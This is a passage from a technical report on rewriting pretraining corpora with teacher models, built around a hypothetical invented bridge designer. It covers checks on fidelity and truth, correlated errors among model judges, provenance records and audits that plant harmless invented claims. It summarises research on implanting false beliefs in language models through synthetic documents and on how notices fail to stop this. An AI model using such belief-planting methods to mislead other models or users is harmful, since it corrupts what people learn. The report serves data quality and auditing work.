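
A second teacher helps with false claims mainly because its disagreements with the first can reveal guesses. If one names Edwin Carrow as the bridge's designer and the other names someone else, at least one is wrong. If both name Carrow, the claim will look better supported than it would with one teacher, even if it is false and both learned it from similar text. The developer should compare the teachers' claims before mixing their output.

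### How much natural text to keep

Nearly every comparison favours a mixture of natural and rewritten text, but the best proportion varies. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and found that good mixtures tended to contain about 30% rephrased text. With large data budgets, models trained on a mixture containing one-third rephrased text reached the same validation loss (their average error in predicting unseen text) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text alone. Training only on textbook-style text, which the teacher generates more freely, gave notably worse results in many subject areas.

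Niklaus and colleagues got the best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text, though every share from 10% to 90% brought gains. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Nguyen and colleagues got better results from 40% rewritten text than from 50%. The studies used different rewrites and measures. Kang and colleagues judged mixtures by prediction error, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, some of which reward the formats their teacher wrote. A developer should therefore test a few ratios on a small student.

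None of these ratios limits false claims. If no natural page names the designer of the Marrowick Bridge, Carrow will be the only candidate whether the corpus is 30% or 80% synthetic.

### Why knowledge scores can rise while false claims spread

The strongest evidence against alarm comes from REWIRE, which gave its teacher a lot of freedom and had no filter for truth. Nguyen and colleagues compared students trained on filtered web text with students trained on an equal mixture of that text and the rewrites:

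| Student and training text | TruthfulQA, first score | TruthfulQA, second score | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, natural only | 0.185 | 0.324 | 0.440 |
| 3 billion, with rewrites | 0.213 | 0.355 | 0.457 |
| 7 billion, natural only | 0.234 | 0.361 | 0.513 |
| 7 billion, with rewrites | 0.266 | 0.406 | 0.543 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The first score is the share of questions for which the student gives the one true answer a higher probability than any false one. The second is the share of probability it gives to true answers, of which there may be several. The world knowledge score is an average over seven tests, including TriviaQA and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

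An increase of 0.032 on TruthfulQA is only about 26 questions and could be chance by itself, but all six comparisons favour the rewrites. The teacher's inventions did not make these students less truthful overall. The most likely explanation is that a 70-billion-parameter teacher has learned many facts that a 7-billion-parameter student hasn't, and that most of what it added was true.

Some of the gain may instead come from variety. The 7-billion-parameter student made four passes over the natural text when trained on it alone, but two over the mixture. Doubling the natural text also reduced the passes to two. That raised the average score over 22 tasks from 42.0 to 42.5, whereas adding rewrites raised it to 44.5. Nguyen and colleagues didn't publish factuality scores for the student trained on the doubled natural text.

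An average score is the net result of gains and losses. The rise in the world knowledge score from 0.513 to 0.543 means 30 more right answers per 1,000 questions. The student could have gained 30 and lost none, or gained 130 and lost 100. Only comparing individual answers would show which happened.

Even that comparison would miss most of the harm from a false claim about an obscure subject. Benchmarks rarely include questions about such subjects, because their designers need questions with well-documented answers. If a test included a question about who designed the Marrowick Bridge, a student that gives a different wrong name each time and one that always names Carrow would both score zero, so the score wouldn't change if a guess became a firm false belief.

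The REWIRE results are therefore good evidence that rewriting can improve a student's general knowledge, but weak evidence about particular false claims.

### Checking fidelity to the source

A fidelity check compares a rewrite with its source document. Kimi K2's developers checked whether each rephrased passage matched its source in meaning, and described this as an initial quality control before training. They didn't publish how many passages failed, and they list minimising hallucinations as an open problem for synthetic data.

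A single score for overall similarity can easily miss one added sentence. Nguyen and colleagues converted sources and rewrites into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close the lists were. Their example of a highly similar pair is the article on bloodless surgery, whose rewrite added a medical claim. An encyclopedia article about the Marrowick Bridge would also stay close to its source even with Carrow's name in it. The score is still useful for catching rewrites that change the subject, such as the guide to OneNote that REWIRE's teacher made from spam.

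Finding individual additions requires checking each claim, as described in the earlier section on measurement. In medicine, part of this check can be done without a judge. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a program called MedCat, which links the medical terms in a patient's record and in its summary to standard medical vocabularies. If a summary mentions a negative leg ultrasound and the record contains no ultrasound, the program can flag it. Matching terms can't catch every error. For example, it misses a summary that pairs a drug with the wrong illness when both appear in the record.

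### Ranking the checks on truth

Once a fidelity check has identified an added claim, the developer needs evidence from outside the source document. The table orders the possible checks from the least to the most independent of the teacher:

| Check | What it contributes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | A second attempt, which can expose guesses | The model's own false beliefs |
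| Another model | Different training and different slips | Errors that both models learned |
| Retrieved web pages | Information that neither model had | Obscure facts, outdated pages and copies of the teacher's text |
| The original record or a database | Evidence close to the event | Anything that the record doesn't cover, and its own mistakes |
| A calculation or a human expert | A result that doesn't depend on any model's memory | Most claims, for a calculation; most of the corpus, for an expert |

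The order is based on how likely each check is to share the teacher's mistakes, not on accuracy or cost. A strong model may be more accurate on a subject than the first web page in a search, but its mistakes are more likely to match the teacher's. The order applies only to checks on truth. The same model may do reasonably well at finding claims that aren't in the source, because both texts are in its prompt and it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

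Retrieved pages have to address the question as well as its subject. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong about who holds the office today. Good sources don't guarantee correct answers. Manrique and colleagues cite research in which commercial legal tools that retrieve documents answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly.

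A calculation can settle derivable claims, such as the bridge's age in 1985. But most added claims don't follow from the text, and only a record or a person who knows the subject can settle them. People also make mistakes and copy one another. An expert who looks up the Marrowick Bridge on a website that the teacher wrote is no longer an independent check.

### How often models share errors

Developers often rely on agreement between models because it takes few resources to check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the least demanding version, asking one model the same question repeatedly. For the study, 53 people each drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Agreement was a weak sign of correctness in every test. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of questions, and that answer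 was wrong for 48% of those questions.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and less consistent, so its agreement was more informative. When it reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. These are 2025 models, but Ding found similar overconfidence in an exploratory check of three newer Claude models. Some of the consistency depended on the order of the answer options rather than on knowledge.

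Different models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same design gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options in the tests. A teacher writing freely can produce many more wrong names than a multiple-choice question offers, so exact agreement is probably less common.

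Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked right answers as wrong when it would have answered differently. A developer who checks a small teacher with a stronger model from the same family should therefore expect the measured error rate to be too low.

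Adding more judges doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, which is close to a fidelity check. The nine counted as 2.18 independent votes under the effective-number formula from the section on independent sources. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

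The right answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the shortage of independent votes was about as severe in a different task, where the judges chose the better of two responses.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which studies product descriptions in online shops, found a more favourable result. Its panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family added more independence than changing the prompt.

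*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the newest audit, includes much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, although they came from different companies.

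The errors of strong and weak models were barely correlated, at 0.07 on average. Adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, up from 1.88, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strong models by themselves reached 93.3%. A weak judge's errors can be independent simply because it makes many of its own, so a developer shouldn't choose judges for independence alone.

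### Two checkers that each miss 20%

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, and the developer deletes any claim that either one rejects. If their misses are independent, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of false claims pass both. If they miss exactly the same claims, the second checker adds nothing and 20% pass. For misses with a correlation r, the share that passes is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

The table uses some of the correlations measured above:

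| Correlation of misses | Where the value comes from | False claims that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers | 40 |
| 0.07 | A strong and a small model (Hossain and colleagues) | 51 |
| 0.39 | Average of nine judges (Kohli) | 102 |
| 0.56 | Three strong models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 130 |
| 1 | Checkers that miss the same claims | 200 |

These values are only illustrative, because the studies measured errors on other tasks. In the earlier hypothetical corpus with 16 million false claims, 640,000 would pass both checkers if their misses were independent, and 3.2 million would pass if both missed the same claims. A developer can measure the overlap in their misses by mixing a few hundred known false claims into the material and counting how many pass both checkers.

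The errors that remain will tend to be claims that several models rate as plausible, and the planting experiments described earlier suggest that a student model learns such claims more easily.

A second checker can also reject more true claims. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, the two together reject 19% when their mistakes are independent and 10% when they coincide. Checkers with independent mistakes therefore catch more errors but discard more good text, and the developer has to decide whether that is worth it for the subject.

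### Keep, mark or delete

The developer then has to act on the results. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repairs for answers with unsupported claims: deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, and rewriting it. All three reduced the share of answers with unsupported content. Deletion reduced it most but kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting reduced it least and kept 80.1%. Deletion also avoids giving a model another chance to add something to the corpus.

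Deleting every unconfirmed addition would discard a lot of truth, though. Suppose that unconfirmed claims are false at the rates in the earlier example, 4% for well-documented subjects and 40% for obscure ones. Deletion would then remove 24 true claims for each false one in the first group, but only 1.5 in the second. A sensible rule is therefore stricter with obscure subjects:

- **Keep** an added claim if a calculation, an expert, a record or a web page that doesn't descend from the teacher confirms it.
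- **Delete** it if such evidence contradicts it. Also delete an unconfirmed claim if it gives a specific detail about an obscure subject, such as a name, date or figure, or if an error could hurt someone, as with a drug dose or a legal rule.
- **Mark** any other unconfirmed claim as unverified, and don't let the teacher use it as a source for further texts.

Under this rule, agreement between models isn't enough to keep a claim, though disagreement is a good reason to look more closely. The developer should remove a rejected claim from every text in its chain, along with any statement that depends on it.

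Marking is the weakest of the three actions. The student trains only on the text, so a mark stored beside it has no effect. The sentence has to express the doubt, for example by saying that an unconfirmed account describes the bridge as a replacement for a ferry. Even then, the student may learn the claim about the ferry without the doubt, just as the medical teacher turned cautious statements into confident ones. If the developer can't word the doubt clearly, it is better to delete the claim.

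Under this rule, the steel arch stays in the Marrowick corpus if a photograph or an engineering register confirms it. Carrow's name comes out of all twenty-one texts, and the essay about his career comes out of the corpus, even if nobody can find out who designed the bridge.

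## Recording where each claim came from

To remove Carrow's name from twenty-one texts, a developer first has to find them. This is easy if the pipeline saved the source page, the prompt and the teacher's name when the teacher wrote each text. The program already has these details in memory at that point, so saving them takes almost no extra work. Without them, the developer has to infer each text's origin from its wording, which works badly for rewritten text.

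### Guessing the origin afterwards

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained classifiers to recognise which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. Other models then rewrote the passages in four ways, and the classifiers tried again. The table shows how often they named the right model:

| Passages | Classifier using word frequencies | Neural classifier |
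|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to hide the author | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

After the change of style, the neural classifier did worse than random guessing, which would score about 14%. Letting a classifier abstain helped with paraphrases, but after the change of style it still picked a single, wrong model for 41% of the passages. Classifiers trained on examples of all four kinds of rewriting were over 99% accurate, but a developer who knows how a corpus was rewritten probably has the pipeline's records anyway.

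Machine text remained almost perfectly distinguishable from human text after every kind of rewriting. That may be partly because the human texts were extracts from filings and the machine texts were summaries.

Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use here. If one teacher wrote the whole corpus, every text gets the same label, so the label can't identify the texts that came from the page about the Marrowick Bridge.

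Armstrong also tested whether a classifier's guess about origin helps to choose training data. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote 160 passages, a selection rule kept 80, and the model trained on those before writing the next batch. One rule kept the passages for which the classifier's guess was least certain, and the other kept those most predictable to a separate model. Over three rounds, in five runs per rule, the models became worse at predicting human text at nearly the same rate under both rules. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7.37 points per round under the origin rule and 7.54 under the other, compared with 7.39 with random selection.

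The experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than about 1.5 points, so it doesn't prove that the rules are equally good. It is also weak evidence about the value of a real record, because one model wrote all the passages in a run and the rule used only the classifier's confidence. But it does give developers a reason not to treat origin as a measure of quality. They need the record to trace a claim, but they still have to check whether the claim is true.

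A different kind of tool examines a whole corpus, or a large piece of one. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, take three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare phrases there are, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine-written text tends to score lower on all three. The tool then computes how far the corpus lies from human text written before language models were common:

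s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is their average in the human text, and Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much each one normally varies and how much they vary together.

In a test on 36 tiny corpora, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of synthetic text. Vocabulary alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.97, probably because the synthetic text came from a few repetitive templates. The tool can't classify a single short text or identify the model that wrote it. Myakala and colleagues also haven't shown that it can distinguish one round of rewriting from several.

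Deleting the highest-scoring pieces can also reduce what the student learns. In a small experiment with eight invented facts, deleting three quarters of the corpus removed some of the documents that contained the facts, and the student's recall fell from 100% to 75% in one run and from 88% to 63% in another. The score can't help anyone find Carrow, and is better suited to warning a developer who is about to buy a corpus of unknown origin.

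### The record, field by field

A provenance record stores which document, model and prompt each text or claim came from. It needs separate parts for texts and claims, because a text rewritten from a good source can still contain an error that the teacher model added.

Suppose the developer made the tutorial for tour guides from the teacher's encyclopedia article, and not directly from the web page. Its entry might look like this:

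| Field | Entry for the tutorial |
|---|---|
| Text | T-7 |
| Source document | Web page W-4471, with the date of the crawl and a fingerprint of the text |
| Input to the teacher | T-1, the encyclopedia article |
| Teacher and version | Teacher A, version 2.1, with the date and temperature |
| Prompt | P-12, "tutorial", version 3 |
| Round of rewriting | 2 |
| Chain | C-4471 |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the page's text. It lets the developer confirm later that an archived copy is the page the teacher worked from, even if the website has changed. The prompt field points to a stored copy of the full prompt, because a small edit, such as dropping a rule against new details, can affect how much the teacher adds. The version lets the developer find everything that version 2.1, for example, wrote about bridges if it turns out to be unreliable on them.

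The input field shows whether twenty texts are rewordings of one article or separate rewrites of the original page. The source field would be the same in both cases. If the teacher combines two pages in one text, the entry needs to list both pages and both chains.

The second part of the record lists the claims the teacher added. Restated and derivable claims don't need entries, because they come from the source document.

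| Added claim | Texts | Depends on | Status | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: The bridge is a steel arch | T-1 to T-21 | – | Confirmed, kept | Engineering register |
| A2: Edwin Carrow designed it | T-1 to T-21 | – | Unconfirmed, deleted | Two models agreed, but no outside record names a designer |
| A3: It replaced a ferry | T-1, T-7 | – | Unconfirmed, marked | Web search found nothing |
| A4: It was Carrow's only work in steel | T-22, the essay on his career | A2 | Deleted with A2 | None |

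The last column should name the evidence. If it contained only "passed", nobody could later distinguish a claim that was checked against a register and confirmed from one that a second model rated plausible.

A chain identifier groups texts by their source page. This works for counting claims that the page makes, but it can overcount the sources of claims that the teacher adds. Suppose two unrelated pages describe the bridge without naming a designer, and the teacher adds Carrow's name to its rewrites of both. The name appears in two chains, but both instances come from one teacher. Added claims should therefore be grouped by the teacher that made them, not by source page.

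The record also goes back only to the page the developer collected, which may itself be a copy of another page. To treat such copies as one source, the developer still has to compare pages, for instance by the names and numbers they contain.

### Three decisions that the record changes

Suppose a county archive's page independently gives the opening date as 1931, and the teacher rewrites it ten times. A simple count would give 31 texts supporting the date and 21 supporting Carrow. With the record, the developer can count sources instead of texts and see that the date has two and Carrow has none, since only the teacher named him. The developer can also put this information in a judge model's prompt. As described earlier, the strongest models weigh dependent reports well when told how the reports depend on one another.

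If the developer draws at most five texts from a chain in each pass, a student's exposures to the bridge texts over four passes fall from 84 to 20. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, recall rose steeply between about 10 and 100 exposures, so this limit could reduce recall considerably. But it would also slow the learning of the opening date. It makes more sense to limit only texts with unconfirmed additions, such as the ferry, and to sample fully checked texts freely. Because a teacher can add the same claim in many chains, the limit should also cover the claim's total appearances.

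When a claim has to be withdrawn, the developer can use these records to find the affected texts. If the original page was wrong about 1931, the developer can look up every text with W-4471 as its source. If Carrow's name is wrong, the developer can use the entry for A2 to find the 21 texts that contain it, and the "depends on" column to find the essay.

The entry for a withdrawn text should stay in the record with the reason for its removal. Before the Iraq war, analysts went back to using a fabricator's report because nobody had attached the warning to it. A pipeline that runs again next year could likewise restore a deleted article if the record doesn't show why it was removed. It also helps to record which version of the corpus each student trained on, because withdrawing a text doesn't remove the claim from a student that has already learned it. The developer can then identify which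 students to test.

### Storage and labour

The hypothetical corpus in the section on measurement has 100 million rewritten documents with two added claims each. At about 500 tokens, or 2,000 bytes, per document, the text takes up 200 gigabytes. These are rough estimates for the record:

| Part of the record | Size per entry | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million texts | 100 bytes | 10 gigabytes |
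| 200 million added claims | 200 bytes | 40 gigabytes |

Storage is no obstacle, because fifty gigabytes fits on a memory stick. The entries for claims take far more work than the entries for texts. The pipeline can fill in the text entries automatically, but someone or something has to find and check the claims. A person who spent five minutes on each claim would need almost 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 working years.

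A model therefore has to do most of this work. Listing the additions at 200 tokens per document would take 20 billion tokens. At the writing speeds Niklaus and colleagues estimate, this would take about 600 hours on one H100 processor with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 17,600 hours with a 70-billion-parameter one. Searching for outside evidence would take more computation.

A smaller record would keep only the entries for texts. With these, the developer can count the sources of claims that come from the pages, limit how often a chain appears, and withdraw everything that descends from a bad page. The entries are much less useful when one addition is wrong. The developer would have to search the chain's texts for Carrow or delete them all, which would also remove the opening date and the steel arch. The developer also wouldn't notice the same invention in other chains.

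A reasonable compromise is to record claims only where errors are likely or especially harmful: for obscure subjects, for topics such as medicine and law, and for any text that the teacher will later use as input. Developers who rewrite a corpus should always keep at least the entry for each text, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

### Showing the origin to the student

So far, only the developer and the pipeline use the record. The developer could also put each claim's origin in the training text, so that the student might learn which sources to trust.

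Showing a student model the source of each text can change what it learns. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter student trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. A student trained without domains averaged 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The final stage was essential, because a student that saw domains throughout training averaged only 50.3 when tested without them.

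Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from learning which documents belong together. A chain identifier also groups documents under an arbitrary code, so it could plausibly work too, though Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

Results for other kinds of label are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also reports faster learning with web addresses, but no noticeable change with quality scores or topics, though topic labels did help in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which uses artificial languages, found that students trained with labels did worse on short prompts, because they had become less able to infer the context without labels. All of these studies measured general performance, so they don't show whether a student gives less credence to claims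 from a bad source.

Errors would be much easier to trace if a student model could cite the sources of its answers from memory. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier. They then taught the model to cite the identifiers for half of the documents and tested it on the other half.

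When the identifier came after every sentence and the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47% of the time. Repeating the identifier this way added about 80% more tokens. A single identifier at the beginning or end worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to individual facts. A single identifier at the end did work reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document, but this makes each answer longer.

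Repetition improved the model's citations only when the repeated versions shared an identifier. Shuffling a document's sentences into several versions under one identifier helped the model cite it. Copying the facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. If this also holds for rewritten corpora, the twenty-one texts about the bridge should carry their shared chain identifier rather than twenty-one different ones.

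Training a model to cite real documents is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and new documents, using each document's title as its identifier. When the title appeared only at the end of the document, the models could often cite the source of a passage they had memorised word for word, but rarely the source of a paraphrased fact. The researchers then had another model write questions and answers that linked titles to facts and facts to titles. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points.

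The remedy involves more model-written text, which could contain additions of its own. A correct citation shows only where the student learned a claim. If the student answers "Carrow" and cites chain C-4471, the answer is still wrong, but an auditor can look up A2 and see that the teacher added it.

**Learning which tags to trust.** The best evidence that a student can learn to trust one source more than another comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", together with separate questions and answers about xyz. Every statement began with one of two tags, each a random string. Statements with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with the questions and answers,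 and statements with the other, unreliable tag never did.

The model then trained on statements about new aliases, without any questions to show which statements were right. It later answered questions about an alias somewhat better if the statement about it had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from text with that tag, although its training data included no explanation of the tags.

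The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it faded as the researchers increased the batch size, so it may be weaker in pretraining with very large batches. In one test, statements with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain why.

A trusted tag can also do harm. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements tagged reliable more than true statements tagged unreliable. Tagging Carrow "confirmed" without checking could therefore be worse than leaving it untagged.

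### Where a student may ignore the tag

A plain warning may do little to stop a student model from learning plausible errors. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each planted document, stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also identified the false parts. Both notices reduced the student's belief in blatant errors but made little or no difference to more plausible claims. The model learned these claims even though it could easily recognise the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. In the same series of experiments, the apparent credibility of the sources also made little difference.

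Only one method completely prevented the student from treating the claims as true. The researchers turned the documents into chats and began each with an instruction stating that the claims were false and that the student should pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the student no longer asserted the claims. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents worked less well. Such an instruction isn't a practical label for a rewritten web page, because the student would probably learn to treat the page's true claims as pretence too.

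Slocum and colleagues also began their standard documents with a meaningless tag. Together, the tag and the ordinary web text in the mixture made the student less likely to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations, but they didn't weaken its belief in the claim much.

These results are compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' if a student learns how much weight to give tagged statements from whether they help it predict other text, and is little affected by what a warning means. If so, a developer who tries tags should use the same tag for unconfirmed additions throughout the corpus, including many about famous subjects, where other texts contradict the false ones. The student might then learn to give tagged statements less weight, including those about the Marrowick Bridge. However, most additions are probably true, so the lesson would be weak, and nobody has tested this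 on a rewritten corpus.

Models also make poor use of information about sources in their prompts. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the choice of a predictor with a stated accuracy. Both moved towards its choice even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have moved them away. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a source's popularity affected models more than its reliability, though neither had much effect (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03 with how far the models' judgements changed). When the models first rated each source themselves, they followed their own ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.46), but those ratings were a poor guide to the source's actual reliability. Newer and larger models were better at recognising true claims but no better at judging sources.

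It is therefore safer for a developer to use the record to decide what goes into the corpus than to rely on the student model to give doubtful claims less weight. Developers should treat visible tags as an experiment.

### Existing documentation and disclosure rules

Current standards describe whole datasets rather than individual claims. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a widely used proposal for documenting data, lists questions about a dataset's purpose, creation, contents and processing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, has audited the licences and attribution of more than 1,800 text datasets. Both can help a developer find out who made a dataset and what sources they used, but neither would show that a teacher model had added a designer's name to one of the documents.

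Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data for each model as a whole. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission set the form of the summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which it describes as a "common minimal baseline".

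The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must give information about several types of data source, including synthetic data, public datasets, private datasets, text scraped from the web and user data. Each type has separate requirements. The template also covers some of the processing, mainly where it affects legal rights such as copyright, and the removal of illegal content.

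The summary can therefore show that a provider trained on synthetic text, but it doesn't trace individual claims. A provider could complete it without knowing how many false claims its teacher had added. Each section has room for voluntary information, and a provider that keeps a provenance record could use it to publish how many claims its teacher added, how many of those the provider checked, and how many it found to be false.

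## Auditing the student for errors inherited from the teacher

A provenance record can show that a teacher put Edwin Carrow's name into twenty-one texts, but not whether those texts are the reason a student gives his name. The student might have guessed the name anyway or learned it from another source. To find the cause, a developer has to compare the student with one that never trained on the texts. The developer can plan this comparison before training by planting claims in the corpus, or look for inherited errors after training.

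### Planting claims in four ways

The laundering thesis is about how a claim's repetition and origin affect the student, so a direct test would plant many claims and vary those two things. The claims should be invented and harmless, such as the names of engineers who designed imaginary bridges. The experimenter assigns each claim at random to one of four arms:

| Arm | Texts that contain the claim |
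|---|---|
| One mention | One text |
| Copies | Twenty identical copies of one text |
| Rewordings | Twenty texts that one teacher wrote from one text |
| Separate records | Twenty texts, each written from a different record |

For the last arm, the experimenter invents twenty records of each bridge, such as a toll ledger and a surveyor's notebook. All twenty name the same engineer, but each has details that the others lack. Writers who can't see one another's work then turn each record into a text.

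The student should train on the same number of words for every claim. If each text has 300 words, the last three arms use 6,000 words per claim, so the first arm needs nineteen texts about something else to match. The kinds of text have to match too, because Slocum and colleagues found that documents such as news articles planted a false fact more effectively than plain expository text with the same number of tokens. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four models one document at a time and asked about invented events. The models answered 80% of questions correctly from encyclopedia entries but only 53% from social media posts, although every document contained enough information for a strong reader to answer.

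The audit should also include a comparison group of claims that are kept out of the training text. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on documents covering two thirds of 100 invented events. The models then did better on multiple-choice questions about those events, but they also improved, by slightly less, on questions about the events they had never seen. They may have learned what such documents typically contain and become better at guessing. Without untrained claims for comparison, an experimenter would count those guesses as learned facts.

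### Four measurements

**Acceptance** is the share of claims for which the student gives the planted name when the question uses new wording.

**Stated confidence** is the probability the student gives when asked how sure it is. This is a weak measure by itself. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) reports that it can depend on training examples that are unrelated to the question but contain words like "confidence". The experimenter should therefore also ask each question many times and count how often the answer stays the same.

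**Resistance to correction** needs its own test, because a consistent answer can still be easy to overturn. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. When misleading context was added, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. The test used true facts, but a planted claim could be just as easy to overturn.

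**The effect on related answers** shows whether the student uses the claim elsewhere. Xu and colleagues combine the main answer with m related ones in a single score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model gives the expected answer to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding rates for the related questions. Suppose a student always names Carrow, but its answers to two related questions fit this claim only 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. Its score is 1 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. In one of the tests with misleading context, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16% on the facts with the highest scores and by 26% on those with the lowest.

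### Reading the differences

Comparing copies with one mention shows the effect of repetition, and comparing rewordings with copies shows the effect of varied wording. The comparison between rewordings and separate records matters most for laundering. A reader who counted sources perfectly would trust a claim equally whether it appeared once, in copies, or in rewordings, and would trust it more if it appeared in separate records. If the student accepts as many claims from one teacher's rewordings as from separate records, it isn't discounting the rewordings for their shared origin.

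A higher score for separate records would be harder to interpret. The student might have discounted the teacher's rewordings, or it might have learned more from texts with more varied details. Ross and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. Giving models five documents of different genres instead of one raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 percentage points, while copies and paraphrases had little effect. The documents came from FictionalQA, where GPT-4o had written everything about an event from a single outline, so the models benefited from variety without any independent sources.

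Two more experimental arms could separate the two explanations. Both would use the same twenty texts, except for one line crediting a record. In one arm, all twenty texts would credit the same ledger, and in the other, each would credit a different record. Any difference in acceptance would then come from the stated origin. If the texts contained no clue to their origin, the student could not take it into account.

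### The arms that researchers have already run

Chang, Park and colleagues ran three of the four arms in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects. The models saw each passage once, ten times verbatim, or in ten paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures.

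Chang and colleagues measured the probability of a key phrase from each passage. Copies raised it more than paraphrases at first, but the models forgot copies faster, and by step 2,000 the probabilities were similar. Testing the student only right after the last insertion would therefore overstate the effect of copies, so the four-arm experiment needs tests at several points.

There was no arm with separate records, and log-probabilities don't show whether a model would defend a claim or use it in related answers. FictionalQA and the study by Ross and colleagues don't test one teacher's rewordings against separate records either, because one model wrote their documents from shared outlines.

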